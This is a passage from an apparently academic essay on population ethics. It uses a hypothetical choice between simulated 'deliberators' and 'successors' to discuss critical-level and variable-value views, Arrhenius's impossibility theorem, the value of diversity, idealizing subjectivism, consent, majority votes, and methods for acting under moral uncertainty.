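Lowering the critical level makes this less shocking but brings back something close to the repugnant conclusion. If the level is 5, the successors are worth 750 billion units, and 751 billion people at welfare level 6 are worth slightly more. Thornley argues that critical-level views can't avoid certain repugnant and sadistic conclusions, and Greaves describes choosing a level as a dilemma for defenders of these views.

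Variable-value views are meant to combine the total and average views. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that rises quickly at first and then levels off. His view is close to the total view when there are few people and close to the average view when there are very many. It avoids the repugnant conclusion but not the sadistic one. In Arrhenius's example, one person has a welfare of 100. With one choice of Ng's function, adding two people with a welfare of 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person with a welfare of −1 gives about 94.

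The philosopher Theodore Sider described another version, which counts the best-off person's welfare in full and each further person's a little less than the last. On this view, adding good lives never makes things worse, and barely good lives can't add up to more than a fixed limit. But if Jim has 100 units of welfare and Bob has 20, taking 40 from Jim and giving them to Bob makes the outcome worse, because Jim's welfare counts for more. Sider offered the view only to show that such a theory is possible.

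### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Parfit hoped that his missing Theory X would avoid such problems. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of these conditions:

1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
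2. For some number of people, giving them all excellent lives instead of barely good ones is worth making one other person slightly worse off, however badly off that person is and whoever else exists.
3. It is at least as good to bring the best-off person down slightly if this brings enough worse-off people up to her new level.
4. There is some number of miserable lives, at some level of misery, such that adding any number of good lives instead is at least as good.
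5. Whatever population already exists, there is some group of excellent lives, and some number of horrible ones, such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the horrible ones along with any number of barely good lives.

Most people would accept each of these conditions at first sight. The total view violates the fifth. Suppose we replace the 10 billion successors with 10 billion people at −50 and 1,301 billion people at 1. The total is then −500 + 1,301 = 801 billion units, which is higher than before, so the total view counts the change as an improvement. Arrhenius calls this the "very repugnant conclusion". The average view and critical-level views with a positive level violate the fourth condition. Arrhenius's proof doesn't assume that every pair of populations can be compared, so it also covers incomplete rankings.

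Sakamoto shows that a ranking can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions and still meet several standard requirements, such as treating everyone alike and favouring transfers from rich to poor. His example adds two scores. One rises with total welfare but has an upper limit, and the other is roughly a geometric mean, which is zero if anyone's welfare is zero or less. With 10 billion successors, each with welfare of 80, the geometric mean is 80, but it falls to zero if the operator adds one person with a neutral life. That one life could cancel much of the value of 10 billion excellent ones. Sakamoto also shows that no ranking can meet all these conditions if it must avoid this kind of result.

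Another response is to accept the repugnant conclusion. As Greaves points out, every theorem so far includes a condition that rules out this conclusion or a close relative, so accepting all these conclusions escapes every theorem. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* extends Arrhenius's results to choices with uncertain outcomes, which include all our real choices. The extension also covers views on which no number of barely good lives can outweigh an excellent one. The paper concludes that we should accept even the very repugnant conclusion, because the alternatives are worse. People who think morality is mainly about duties can't ignore the problem either, since Arrhenius has proved similar theorems about which outcome we ought to choose.

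The theorems cast more doubt on some verdicts about the deliberators than on others. A life at 60 is far better than one barely worth living. Someone who finds the repugnant conclusion intolerable could adopt a critical level of 20 and would still find a net loss of 400 billion units when there is room for both groups. They would need a critical level of at least 60 to find no loss, and any level above 60 implies that a large enough number of lives as good as the deliberators' is worse than a world of misery. The figure of 600 billion is open to dispute, but it's fairly hard to find an attractive impersonal theory on which adding the deliberators would make things worse.

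### Achievements and distinct ways of life

The loss might include more than welfare. The deliberators would have written music, settled arguments and made friends. But adding these to the total risks counting them twice, because the 60 units already include whatever makes a deliberator's life good for her. If her friendships account for 15 of those units, that benefit can't be counted again. The absence of these friendships could be a further loss only if they would make the world better apart from their benefit to the friends.

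Achievements are a more plausible case. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares the first expedition to reach the South Pole with the thousandth. The first seems to have a special value, even if the thousandth group of explorers enjoy themselves just as much. Working out what the future should contain might be a first of this kind for a civilization. If somebody ran the deliberators for 40 years, their achievement is already part of history, and stopping them prevents only what they would have achieved later. If an AI merely predicted their conclusion, the deliberators achieved nothing. Somebody else could still be the first to work it out, perhaps even one of the successors, if the AI doesn't reveal the answer.

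The deliberators' way of life might also have been unlike any other. Thomas Aquinas thought that although an angel is better than a stone, it doesn't follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone. Similarly, even if a successor is better off than a deliberator, it doesn't follow that 20 billion successors are better than 10 billion of each. This could explain why someone might miss the deliberators in particular, which the total view couldn't.

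Variety is appealing partly because of its effects. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) begins with reasons of this kind from the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen. If people care intensely about different things, society can pursue many goals at once, and a few people with unusual moral views may discover something important. These are good reasons to want variety among people who are still deliberating, but weaker reasons to add the deliberators to a finished world in which everyone's welfare is already fixed.

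In *Valuing Diversity*, Livermore (2024) tries to isolate the value of variety itself with a case called Copied Colonies. A society is sending ships to distant stars, each with frozen embryos for a colony of about a million people. It can build more ships if every colony starts with genetically identical embryos, but the colonies will then stay extremely similar. Starting each colony with different embryos would mean fewer colonies but a greater range of human experience. Livermore stipulates that the identical colonies would have more total welfare, even allowing for the risk that one disaster destroys them all, and that the colonists don't mind having near-copies elsewhere. Anyone who still sees something better about the varied colonies values variety for its own sake. On this view, the extinction of the Neanderthals was a grave loss because they probably experienced the world very differently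 from us.

Livermore suggests measuring variety with an index developed by the economist Martin Weitzman. You start with one member of a set, repeatedly add whichever remaining member is closest to those already included, and sum the distances. Suppose the successors have two cultures at a distance of 4. If the deliberators' culture is at a distance of 1 from one of these and at least 4 from the other, adding it raises the index from 4 to 5. If it is at a distance of 9 from both, the index rises to 13. Deliberators who closely resemble the successors therefore add little variety, although they add just as much welfare as more distinctive deliberators would.

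Livermore accepts that this could conflict with treating people equally. If there is only enough medicine for one of two equally large groups, the value of variety gives us a reason to save the group with the rarer culture, which seems unfair to the others. He thinks it could be more reasonable to use variety to decide who receives a scarce fertility treatment, since that affects which people will exist. An operator who hasn't run anyone faces a choice like the one about fertility treatment, and she could prefer a more varied population without treating any deliberator or successor unfairly. If she has already run the deliberators, her choice is more like the one about medicine.

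### When similar lives add less

MacAskill's draft turns the value of variety into a complete theory for ranking outcomes, starting from what he calls the monoculture problem. On most theories, the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to find the life that yields the most welfare per unit of resources and copy it as often as possible. This follows from two principles that nearly everyone accepts. Raising everyone in a varied world of excellent lives to the level of the best-off person must be an improvement. A world that contains only copies of the best-off person has the same welfare levels as this improved world, so if only welfare levels matter, the two are equally good. The world of copies must therefore be better than the original varied one.

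MacAskill finds this implausible, partly because most of us wouldn't choose to spend an extremely long life repeating our single best moment, even if we were guaranteed never to get bored. In his theory, possible kinds of experience form a landscape, and each good experience lights up a small area around its own kind. The more light an area already has, the less another experience adds, and no area can get brighter than a fixed limit. The value of the world is the total brightness of the landscape, minus a similar total for bad experiences.

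This blocks the Mere Addition Paradox if barely good experiences, however many there are, can light up only a small part of the landscape. MacAskill admits that he makes this assumption partly because it gives the right result. He also argues that some experiences, such as a flash of creative insight, cannot be barely good. In *Value Holism*, Chappell had already considered the value of diversity as a response to the repugnant conclusion. Livermore suspects that people dislike the conclusion partly because they picture a swarm of identical people.

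A simplified version shows how much resemblance could matter. The draft's toy example turns an amount of welfare *x* into the value *x*/(*x* + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Suppose we measure welfare in units of 400 billion, so that the successors have 2 and the deliberators 1.5, and treat each group as belonging to one kind.

| Outcome | If the two groups are completely different | If they are the same kind |
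|---|---|---|
| Successors only | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.67 + 0.60 = 1.27 | 0.78 |
| 20 billion successors | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the deliberators are completely different from the successors, adding them nearly doubles the value of the outcome and is much better than adding another 10 billion successors. If they are the same kind, they add only 0.11, and adding 10 billion more successors instead would be slightly better.

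Variety can reverse the choice when there is room for only one group. Suppose a distant planet already has 10 billion people just like the successors. Creating the successors here then adds only 0.80 − 0.67 = 0.13, while creating completely different deliberators adds 0.60. The operator's choice depends on who lives on another planet, just as it depended on ancient Egypt under the average view. MacAskill thinks this is much less strange when the distant people are near-copies of the ones we might create, and that seems right. If trillions of identical Egyptian societies had already existed, it would be natural to want to create something different.

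But the table makes similar lives lose value much faster than MacAskill's own theory does. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, he explains that an exact copy of a good life should add almost as much value as the first. The decline might become important only after trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. On that assumption, 10 billion deliberators would add nearly 600 billion units even if they closely resembled the successors, almost the same as on the total view. Their resemblance would matter far more in a future that already contained an astronomical number of people like them.

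It also matters which units we compare. MacAskill leans towards counting experiences instead of whole lives, because counting lives might require us to help people with unusual lives before worse-off people with ordinary ones. Most of a deliberator's experiences, such as eating breakfast or hearing a cello, would probably have close equivalents among the successors, though a few, such as changing your mind after 600 years of argument, might not. One of MacAskill's readers suggested comparing larger units. If good relationships need people who differ from one another, the best future would contain whole communities, and the reader didn't think that endless copies of an improved Earth would obviously be worse than a more varied universe. Someone who agrees would have little reason to want a second civilization just because it was different.

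Thornley objects that moving from a world of copies to a varied one can make someone worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that variety is a feature of the world as a whole, just as it is of a life, and we don't complain that some moments in a life are less wonderful than the best one. The objection is less serious for the operator if she is choosing between creating the deliberators and creating 10 billion more successors, because the two groups are different people and nobody gets 60 who could have had 80. It applies in full if she makes the successors less happy to make them more varied.

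MacAskill considers the strongest objection to his theory to be about misery. If suffering also counts for less when there is already a lot of similar suffering, then adding 100 million depressed deliberators to a world full of depressed people might do almost no harm. Livermore avoids this by giving weight to variety only among good experiences and counting all suffering in full. But in MacAskill's theory, good experiences can't add up to more than a fixed limit, so if suffering counted in full, enough lives just slightly below neutral would outweigh any amount of happiness. Both answers have drawbacks, but counting suffering in full seems safer for an operator about to create 10 billion people.

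*Eigenism* (Hendrycks 2026) also gives less weight to people who are alike but rejects the impersonal standpoint. On this view, an agent or community should multiply each person's welfare by how much that person carries of its own "pattern", meaning its history, relationships and values. People who carry the same piece of the pattern share the credit for it. If everyone carries all the same pieces, each of *n* people gets 1/*n* of the credit, and the sum is their average welfare. "Successors only" then scores 80 and "both" scores 70, so adding deliberators who carry exactly what the successors carry makes things worse. But if each group carries a different half of the pattern, "successors only" scores 80/2 = 40 and "both" scores 40 + 30 = 70.

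Hendrycks's approach could favour the deliberators even when there is room for only one group. A civilization that began with copies and emulations of real people might carry 90% of our pattern, while successors whom an AI built from a specification might carry 50%. The deliberators would then score 0.9 × 60 = 54 and the successors 0.5 × 80 = 40. This is close to Cohen's bias towards what already exists, and many people would find it appealing. But a community with a different history could apply the same formula to the same two populations and get the opposite ranking. The scores therefore measure the loss to us rather than the loss to the world, which is what matters on an impersonal view.

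## What the deliberators' own choice settles

Suppose a woman tells her family that she doesn't want a party for her eightieth birthday. If the only reason for a party was to give her what she wanted, that reason is gone. Her answer is also evidence that the party would be dull, since she has been to many family parties and may know what this one would be like. And if her children had promised her a party, she has released them from that promise, though she can't release them from one they made to her twin brother.

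The deliberators' choice of "successors only" could make that outcome the best one, be evidence that it is best, or waive a claim that the deliberators would otherwise have had.

What the deliberators' choice shows also depends on their options. If they left themselves out when there was room for only 10 billion people, we can't infer that they would have done the same with room for 20 billion. Their choice also doesn't imply that the outcomes they rejected contained nothing good. Suppose that on Christiano's scale from 0 to 1, they would report 0.9 for "successors only", 0.7 for "deliberators only" and 0.2 for an empty world. By their own standards, their lives would have been well worth having, so leaving themselves out would forgo something good even if they chose correctly.

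### Whether the choice can make the outcome best

*On the limits of idealized values* defines idealizing subjectivism as the view that something is valuable in itself, relative to a person, if and only if she would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealizing procedure, and because she would. For example, she might want it or endorse it after learning all the facts or arguing with copies of herself. The "because" matters, since someone who thinks value is independent of us could agree that a fully informed person would want whatever is valuable, much as a good thermometer shows the right temperature. A subjectivist thinks that her idealized attitudes make the thing valuable.

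If the operator treats the whole civilization's deliberation as her own idealizing procedure, and it ends in "successors only", that outcome is by definition best relative to her. The deliberators could still be wrong about an ordinary fact, such as how many people the hardware can hold. But once they know all the facts, their choice can't be wrong. A critic who complains that 600 billion units of welfare have gone to waste merely has different values. The same would be true if the deliberators chose "deliberators only" or an empty world.

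The view is appealing partly because it explains how we can be mistaken now, as Fred was when he asked for the box without the diamond. Correcting factual mistakes is enough for someone who already has clear, consistent aims. Most of us don't, so the procedure must also settle conflicts among our values, and there are many ways to do that.

This leads to an objection from indeterminacy. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. If it would turn you into one, it isn't clear whether your idealization should include reading it. The order in which you read things might matter too. One deliberating civilization might read the novel in its tenth year and choose "deliberators only", while another with the same founder reads it in its nine-hundredth year, isn't impressed, and chooses "successors only". If both procedures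 are equally good, idealizing subjectivism gives the operator no answer.

She might try to use whichever procedure she would choose if she were idealized, but she would need a procedure to find out which one that is. Carlsmith compares this circularity to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote using the best rule. Requiring that a procedure produce people who approve of it doesn't help, because someone you had brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably be grateful to you. Adding more checks doesn't end the regress either. If ten copies of you think for a thousand years, and another ten spend a thousand years on each step of their reasoning, you can still ask why there weren't a hundred.

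One reply is that all the reasonable procedures might reach the same conclusion. Another is that we can tolerate some disagreement among them. Carlsmith thinks none of his plausible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagree about other things. This second reply works well for bricks but is less helpful in the ten-billion case, where careful people already disagree and have good arguments on several sides.

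Carlsmith's last objection would apply even if every procedure gave the same answer. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replied that the friend could simply reject that self, since "your counterfactual self does not bind you." Similarly, when the operator learns that the deliberators would choose "successors only", she learns a fact about them and still has to decide whether to defer to their choice. She therefore bears some of the responsibility if there are no deliberators.

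In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano agreed that idealization doesn't work as a definition of what is good. He still thought it a useful heuristic for people who are too busy fending off catastrophes to work out what is good themselves. They can often imagine a version of themselves whom they would trust more, and let that version decide how to idealize further, in small steps, with each version approving the next. This seems a better reason to listen to the deliberators, but it treats their choice only as evidence of what is good, and that evidence could be misleading.

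### How far to trust the choice as evidence

If value doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, ideal reflection might always discover it, or might sometimes miss it. Carlsmith points out that even if reflection can miss it, reflecting as well as you can is still your best chance of finding the truth. But in that case, 10 billion people could reflect for a thousand years, agree completely and be wrong.

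The deliberators' choice is good evidence of which outcome is best only if they would probably have chosen differently had another outcome been best. Wei Dai, an early reader of Christiano's proposal, worried in 2012 that if egoism is the right morality, or our real values have a large selfish component, the simulated people would eventually realize this and have the AI favour them. Their choice would then be evidence of what was good for them, and the people outside would have no reason to treat it as advice.

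Deliberators' beliefs about their own situation could also bias them. Christiano remarked that his views about the moral relevance of hypothetical people would change if he found himself in a clearly hypothetical situation.

The change could go either way. A deliberator who thinks "I'm hypothetical, and I obviously matter" might give hypothetical people far more weight than anyone outside would. Another might decide that hypothetical people have nothing to lose, and so readily leave herself out. In both cases, the deliberators' verdict on whether to include people like themselves would partly reflect their odd position.

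A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is room for 20 billion, the operator initially thinks it 50% likely that "successors only" is better than "both", and unbiased deliberators would pick the better outcome 90% of the time. The table gives her updated probability that "successors only" is better, once she learns what the deliberators chose.

| What she thinks of the deliberators | They choose "successors only" | They choose "both" |
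|---|---|---|
| They are unbiased | 90% | 10% |
| 50% chance that they would include themselves regardless | 90% | 37% |
| 50% chance that they would leave themselves out regardless | 63% | 10% |

Each bias weakens the evidence for the outcome it favours. If the operator suspects selfishness, a choice of "both" hardly persuades her, but a choice of "successors only" persuades her as much as before. Deliberators who chose "successors only" might therefore seem especially trustworthy, like a witness who testifies against her own interests.

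But testimony against a witness's own interests is more convincing only if she knows what she stands to lose. Deliberators who believe they are hypothetical may think they are giving up nothing. If somebody is in fact running them, they are wrong, and 10 billion people may have agreed to give up their lives because of that mistake. If nobody is running them, they may be right that leaving themselves out harms no one, but they have still not weighed their lives against anything. The operator would need to know their reasons as well as their conclusion.

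Christiano later tried a design that avoids this problem. Ideally, the people who determine the AI's goal would be indistinguishable from people who will really live in the world it brings about, so nobody could conclude from their surroundings that they were hypothetical. Each would assess only their own future. If the people in one possible future found that the AI couldn't give them what they wanted, it would aim for a different future. But Christiano saw that some of them might come to regret something in their world's past and keep quiet about it, because reporting it would mean that they never existed. He didn't think it was clear how to handle that. Making people feel real reduces the bias that comes from believing they are hypothetical, but it may well make them more reluctant to report such regrets.

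Having many deliberators adds less evidence than it would if they judged independently. If 10 billion people did so and each were right just 51% of the time, the majority would almost certainly be right. But the deliberators have heard the same arguments for a thousand years, and their society may have been built on one founder's idea of a good one. Agreement among ten civilizations with different founders would be better evidence, but an operator who ran all ten in full would have created 100 billion people to get it.

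### Consent from people who exist

If somebody has run the deliberators for 40 years, each of them has a strong claim not to be stopped and would lose 36 units of welfare if she were. She might waive the claim, as a patient can refuse treatment that would keep her alive. The operator then wouldn't wrong her by stopping her, or at least not in the usual way, but she would still lose the 36 units. Similarly, if Tom had released the novelist from her promise to write the thriller, the novelist wouldn't have wronged him by writing the saga, but he would still have spent two years on his notes.

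Bostrom and Shulman think that an AI capable of informed consent shouldn't have to work without giving it. They also warn that consent doesn't reliably protect AIs, even ones as capable as human adults, because somebody may have engineered it. They would like AIs to be likely to approve of being created, but they think we should try not to create a miserable mind even if it would approve. *Digital Minds* notes a similar worry that it might be a kind of moral tragedy for conscious beings to serve humans, even if they consent enthusiastically.

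This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to run a civilization and then stop it with a clear conscience. The easiest way to get the deliberators' agreement is to choose a self-effacing founder, or to leave out whatever makes people want to go on living. Carlsmith discusses a test for telling persuasion from manipulation, which he credits partly to Shulman. If a fiery speaker could have convinced you of anything, that counts against the idea that you were properly convinced. Similarly, if the deliberators would have agreed to whatever the operator wanted, their agreement to being stopped does very little to justify stopping them. The test isn't perfect, since people would also have loved a different home town if they had grown up there, and that doesn't make their attachment to their own any less real.

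If nobody ever runs the deliberators, an AI's prediction that they would consent is unnecessary, because there is nobody to give consent and, on most views of merely possible people, no claim to waive. The prediction would matter if the deliberators existed and somebody used it instead of asking them. A surgeon may have to guess what an unconscious patient would want, but she shouldn't guess while the patient is awake and able to answer. Similarly, an operator can ask the deliberators if their civilization is running, and if she has paused it, she can usually resume it and then ask.

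### A vote of 70% to 30%

So far the deliberators have agreed. Suppose instead that 7 billion vote for "successors only" and 3 billion vote against it at year 40.

If the vote is only a prediction, the dissenters have no lives to lose. The result is weaker evidence than a unanimous vote would have been, especially if the minority had better arguments. Idealizing subjectivism makes value relative to each person, so it doesn't make the majority's view the answer for everybody. If 3 billion people would still prefer "both" after ideal reflection, "both" is better relative to them.

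If the deliberators exist, stopping all of them would take 252 billion units from people who agreed to it and 108 billion from people who didn't. A majority can often decide about things that a group owns or does together. The majority of a choir can vote to disband it even if the others want to continue, but it can't vote to stop them from ever singing again. Each deliberator's claim not to be stopped belongs to her, so the 7 billion who agreed can waive only their own claims.

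Those who leave can still make things worse for the rest. When most of the people in a village emigrate, those who stay lose neighbours and a school, yet the emigrants haven't obviously wronged them. The 3 billion would similarly lose friends and relatives whose departure they had no right to forbid. The majority can settle only limited matters on behalf of everyone, perhaps which successors should fill the places that become free, or what the civilization reports as its collective opinion.

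The operator can usually respect the dissenters without ignoring the vote. If there is room for 20 billion, she can let the 3 billion dissenters finish their lives beside all 10 billion successors. If there is room for only 10 billion, she can start with 7 billion successors and add the rest later. Replacing a deliberator at year 40 adds only 12 units, so keeping the dissenters means forgoing 36 billion units. That is much less than the 108 billion units she would take from them by replacing them against their will.

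She might argue that the dissenters would agree if they thought for another thousand years. Even if they would, Carlsmith's reply to his friend applies even more strongly here. The dissenters are free to reject the people they would become, and it would be strange to stop them now because of an agreement they would reach only if they were allowed to continue.

If the deliberators had agreed at the start to accept the majority's decision, the operator would have a better argument. But some of them might have been born after that agreement, and most people think that someone who volunteers for a dangerous expedition is allowed to change her mind before the dangerous part. An early agreement could reasonably bind a dissenter to accept the official verdict, but it's much harder to believe that it binds her to die.

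The early rules may also have decided the result. Christiano observed that the first steps of idealization can change the balance of power within a group, and copying makes this especially easy. Bostrom and Shulman think that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, we will have to regulate their creation or change "one person, one vote". Suppose the vote is 7 billion to 3 billion in favour, but 5 billion of the votes in favour come from copies of the founder. If the copies share a single vote, only about 40% are in favour. The lower figure is probably better evidence, because near-copies are likely to make the same mistakes. Neither way of counting changes whose consent is needed, since every copy has a life of her own and can waive only her own claim to it.

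### The choice as one side of a trade

Wei Dai also suggested thinking of Christiano's arrangement as a trade. The AI wants a high number from the civilization, whose inhabitants care about our world but can't directly influence it. The AI can therefore turn our world into a utopia in exchange for the inhabitants making the number high. Philosophers and AI researchers call this kind of exchange "acausal trade", because the two sides never communicate and each relies on its expectations about the other. Wei Dai called such an AI "Instrumentally Friendly", since it helps people only to get something else.

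If the deliberators are trading partners, they are entitled to what they agreed to receive, which was the world they asked for. If they asked for "successors only" and the AI delivers it, the AI owes them nothing more, so it isn't unfair to give them no share of what they helped to bring about. Similarly, a woman who sells her house on condition that the buyer gives the money to a hospital isn't also entitled to some of the money.

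She would have a complaint if the buyer kept the money. Deliberators who exist would have a similar complaint if they had asked for "both" and the AI left them out. If nobody has run them, there is no one to complain. The AI would still have a reason to deliver "both", because it wants a high number and expects a low one otherwise, but that reason is not an obligation to anyone.

A different way of dividing the gains might do more for the dissenters. Oesterheld, writing about cooperation between civilizations in distant parts of a very large universe, argues that to get the full gains from trade, collaborators should all maximize the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions, which measure how well each outcome satisfies each of them. Suppose every deliberator gets equal weight, each of the 7 billion prefers "successors only" to "both" by 1 point, and each of the 3 billion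 prefers "both" by 3 points. "Both" then wins by 9 billion points to 7 billion, although it lost the vote.

Oesterheld's argument doesn't establish a claim for deliberators whom an AI has only predicted. The collaborators he describes live somewhere, and taking their values into account makes it more likely that they will do the same for us in the places they control. A civilization that nobody runs has no place where it could do this. If the deliberators do exist, in a computer or in some remote part of the universe, the operator may have something to gain from including them. But the 3 billion who voted against being stopped are alive and object, and that is a much stronger reason not to stop them than anything they could offer her in exchange.

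## Deciding when the moral theories disagree

Suppose the operator knows every fact about the ten-billion case, including how much room there is and how good each life would be. She may still not know whether to add the deliberators to a world of successors, because she isn't sure which theory of population ethics is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a similar problem on a smaller scale. Alice has £20, which could buy her a restaurant meal or protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do in each case, but not how much she owes to distant strangers.

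### Averaging across theories

One method is to average across the theories, weighting each by your credence, or degree of belief, in it. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. To find the option's expected choiceworthiness, you multiply its choiceworthiness under each theory by your credence in that theory and add the results. You then choose the option with the highest total. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, compare this to locking a bicycle, which makes sense even though a thief probably won't come, because turning a key is much less trouble than losing the bike.

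Suppose there is room for 20 billion people and nobody has run the deliberators. On the total view, adding them is worth 600 billion units. The table shows two ways the operator might divide her credence, with all values in billions of units.

| Her credences | From the total view | From the other theory | Expected value of adding the deliberators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% total view, 90% a theory indifferent to adding them | 0.1 × 600 = 60 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | +60 |
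| 10% total view, 90% a critical level of 70 | 0.1 × 600 = 60 | 0.9 × (−100) = −90 | −30 |

In both rows she is 90% sure that adding the deliberators wouldn't make the world better, but in the first row, under this method, she should add them anyway. An indifferent theory contributes zero whatever she does, so it can't outweigh a theory that favors adding them. Even if her credence in the total view were only 0.1%, the expected value of adding them would still be 0.6 billion units.

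Even under the theory that was indifferent to adding the deliberators, adding them could be bad if it harmed people who already exist. Suppose it would take *x* billion units of welfare from those people. Both that theory and the total view include this loss, so the expected value of adding the deliberators falls to 60 − *x* billion units. The operator should then add them only if the loss is less than 60 billion units.

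This calculation also leaves out some people who think new lives are neutral. They follow Rabinowicz in thinking that a world with the deliberators is neither better nor worse than one without them, nor exactly as good. A value of zero can't represent this view, because it would make the two worlds equally good. Greaves and Ord set such theories aside because it's unclear how to include them in an average.

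In the second row, the two theories differ only in their critical level. Greaves and Ord point out that such theories combine into a single theory whose critical level is the credence-weighted average of theirs. Here it is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 70 = 63. Each deliberator's welfare is 3 units below that level, for a total of −30 billion. If the operator's credence in the total view rose above one in seven, or about 14%, adding them would be the better choice under this method.

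### What one theory's units are worth in another's

The average view is harder to include. Adding the deliberators lowers average welfare by 10 points and raises total welfare by 600 billion units, but nothing in either theory determines how many units a point of the average is worth. Suppose the operator has 10% credence in the total view and 90% in the average view. If a point is worth one unit, the average view hardly affects the result, and she should add the deliberators. If a point is worth 10 billion units, the amount needed to make each of 10 billion people one unit better off, the result is 60 − 90 = −30 billion, and she should leave them out.

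Some philosophers conclude that nobody can compare units across theories, in which case the method doesn't work at all. Greaves and Ord describe three more hopeful replies:

- We can look for cases where two theories agree and match their units there. For example, the total view and a view that counts only existing people may both value a year of healthy life for someone alive today. They then differ only about who else counts.
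- We can rescale each theory so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same. With only two options, every theory that isn't indifferent then has the same amount at stake, and whichever side has more credence wins.
- We can suppose that all theories already use one universal scale, and that each theory has versions that treat everything as more or less important. This makes comparisons meaningful, but it doesn't tell the operator how much credence to give each version.

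### How large numbers decide the answer

Suppose there are *n* deliberators and *n* successors. Adding the deliberators is worth 60*n* units on the total view, but it lowers the average by 10 points however large *n* is. So if the exchange rate between the theories stays fixed, the total view will decide the matter once the population is large enough, even if the operator has almost no credence in it. Greaves and Ord show that the same happens with variable-value theories and with theories that count only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Critical-level views are an exception, because their figures also grow with the population. With an effective level of 63, adding *n* deliberators is worth −3*n*, so a larger population strengthens the case against adding them.

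This can affect real decisions. In one of Greaves and Ord's examples, the present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. They assume that if humanity avoids imminent extinction, it will last another million years on average, with 7 billion people per century. The total view then favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it. Someone should make the sacrifice if their credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view.

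You might take this as a reason to reject the method. A tiny credence in a theory on which it's good to set cats on fire shouldn't determine what anyone does, however much value the theory assigns to it. Greaves and Ord agree about the cats but think the total view is different, because nobody who knows the arguments should have a credence in it below about 1%. That is a good reply for an operator with 10% credence, but a weaker defence of the method, which would lead to the same choice in the first row of the table if her credence were one in a billion.

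A simple alternative is to follow whichever theory you find most likely, but then your choice can depend on how finely you divide the theories. Suppose the operator divides her 90% credence equally among ten critical-level views, with levels between 65 and 75. Each has 9%, so she would now follow the total view, which has 10%, although she is still 90% sure that it's wrong.

### Letting the theories bargain

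Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a method that doesn't need a common unit. You imagine a representative for each theory and give each a share of your resources equal to your credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares separately or make a deal. If a deal would benefit them all, they choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. Multiplying one theory's figures by a million multiplies the product for every deal by a million, so the best deal stays the same. A theory therefore doesn't gain influence merely because it assigns enormous stakes.

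Suppose the successors already have their 10 billion places and the operator has to decide what to do with the other 10 billion. In the second mixture, the representative of the total view controls 1 billion places and fills them with deliberators, and the other representative leaves the remaining 9 billion empty. In the first mixture, the other representative is indifferent to what happens to those 9 billion. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case in which George is torn between a demanding utilitarianism and common-sense morality. They think he may give to charity either all his spare money or only the share that matches his credence in utilitarianism. By the same reasoning, the operator may create either 1 billion deliberators or all 10 billion, whereas expected choiceworthiness favours creating all 10 billion.

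If the spare places could hold more people like the successors, the representatives in the second mixture wouldn't disagree. A life at 80 is above the critical level of 70, so both would rather fill every place with such people, leaving none for deliberators.

Bargaining is less attractive when the choice is all or nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving each representative a lottery ticket, which in the second mixture would mean a 10% chance of creating all the deliberators. They disagree about whether it's acceptable to settle moral questions at random. They also suggest choosing the option with the best chance of winning, in which case the operator would not create the deliberators.

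The result can also depend on which choices the representatives discuss together. If one representative cares most about the deliberators and another about how the successors are governed, each could give way on the question they care less about, but only if both questions are open at once. Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt raised this problem for an earlier bargaining method. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that people should bargain over everything they can decide now. In *A bargaining theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, an early version of their work, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness, but they left the question open in the published version.

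### What people say when asked

The operator may wonder what other people think, since so much depends on her credences. Philosophers often treat it as common sense that creating new happy lives is morally neutral. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) tests whether other people agree.

In one experiment, 157 Americans imagined adding one extremely happy or extremely unhappy person to a world of a million people with neutral lives. They rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning that the two worlds were equally good. Adding the happy person got an average rating of 5.06, and adding the unhappy person got 3.08. Another 369 Americans rated adding a happy person at 5.64 when the world was empty and 4.74 when it already had 10 billion neutral lives. On average, then, participants treated creating a happy life as good rather than neutral,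 and about as good as creating an unhappy life is bad.

Participants were less enthusiastic about adding billions of people. In another experiment, 402 people chose between civilizations in which everyone was happy and overcrowding was not a problem. They clearly preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. Caviola and colleagues also report an earlier survey by the economist Spears, which compared populations of 10 billion and "many more". In that survey, 46% of participants thought the larger population was better if everyone had an excellent life, but only 35% thought so if the lives were merely good.

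In the experiment that most closely matches adding the deliberators, 237 people compared a population of 1,000 at a happiness level of 100 with the same population plus 1,000 more people at 50. Participants told to follow their gut preferred the smaller population, with an average rating of 3.11, while those told to reflect were close to indifferent, at 3.86. So although the public welcomes one extra happy person, it may not welcome a second group that is less happy than the first.

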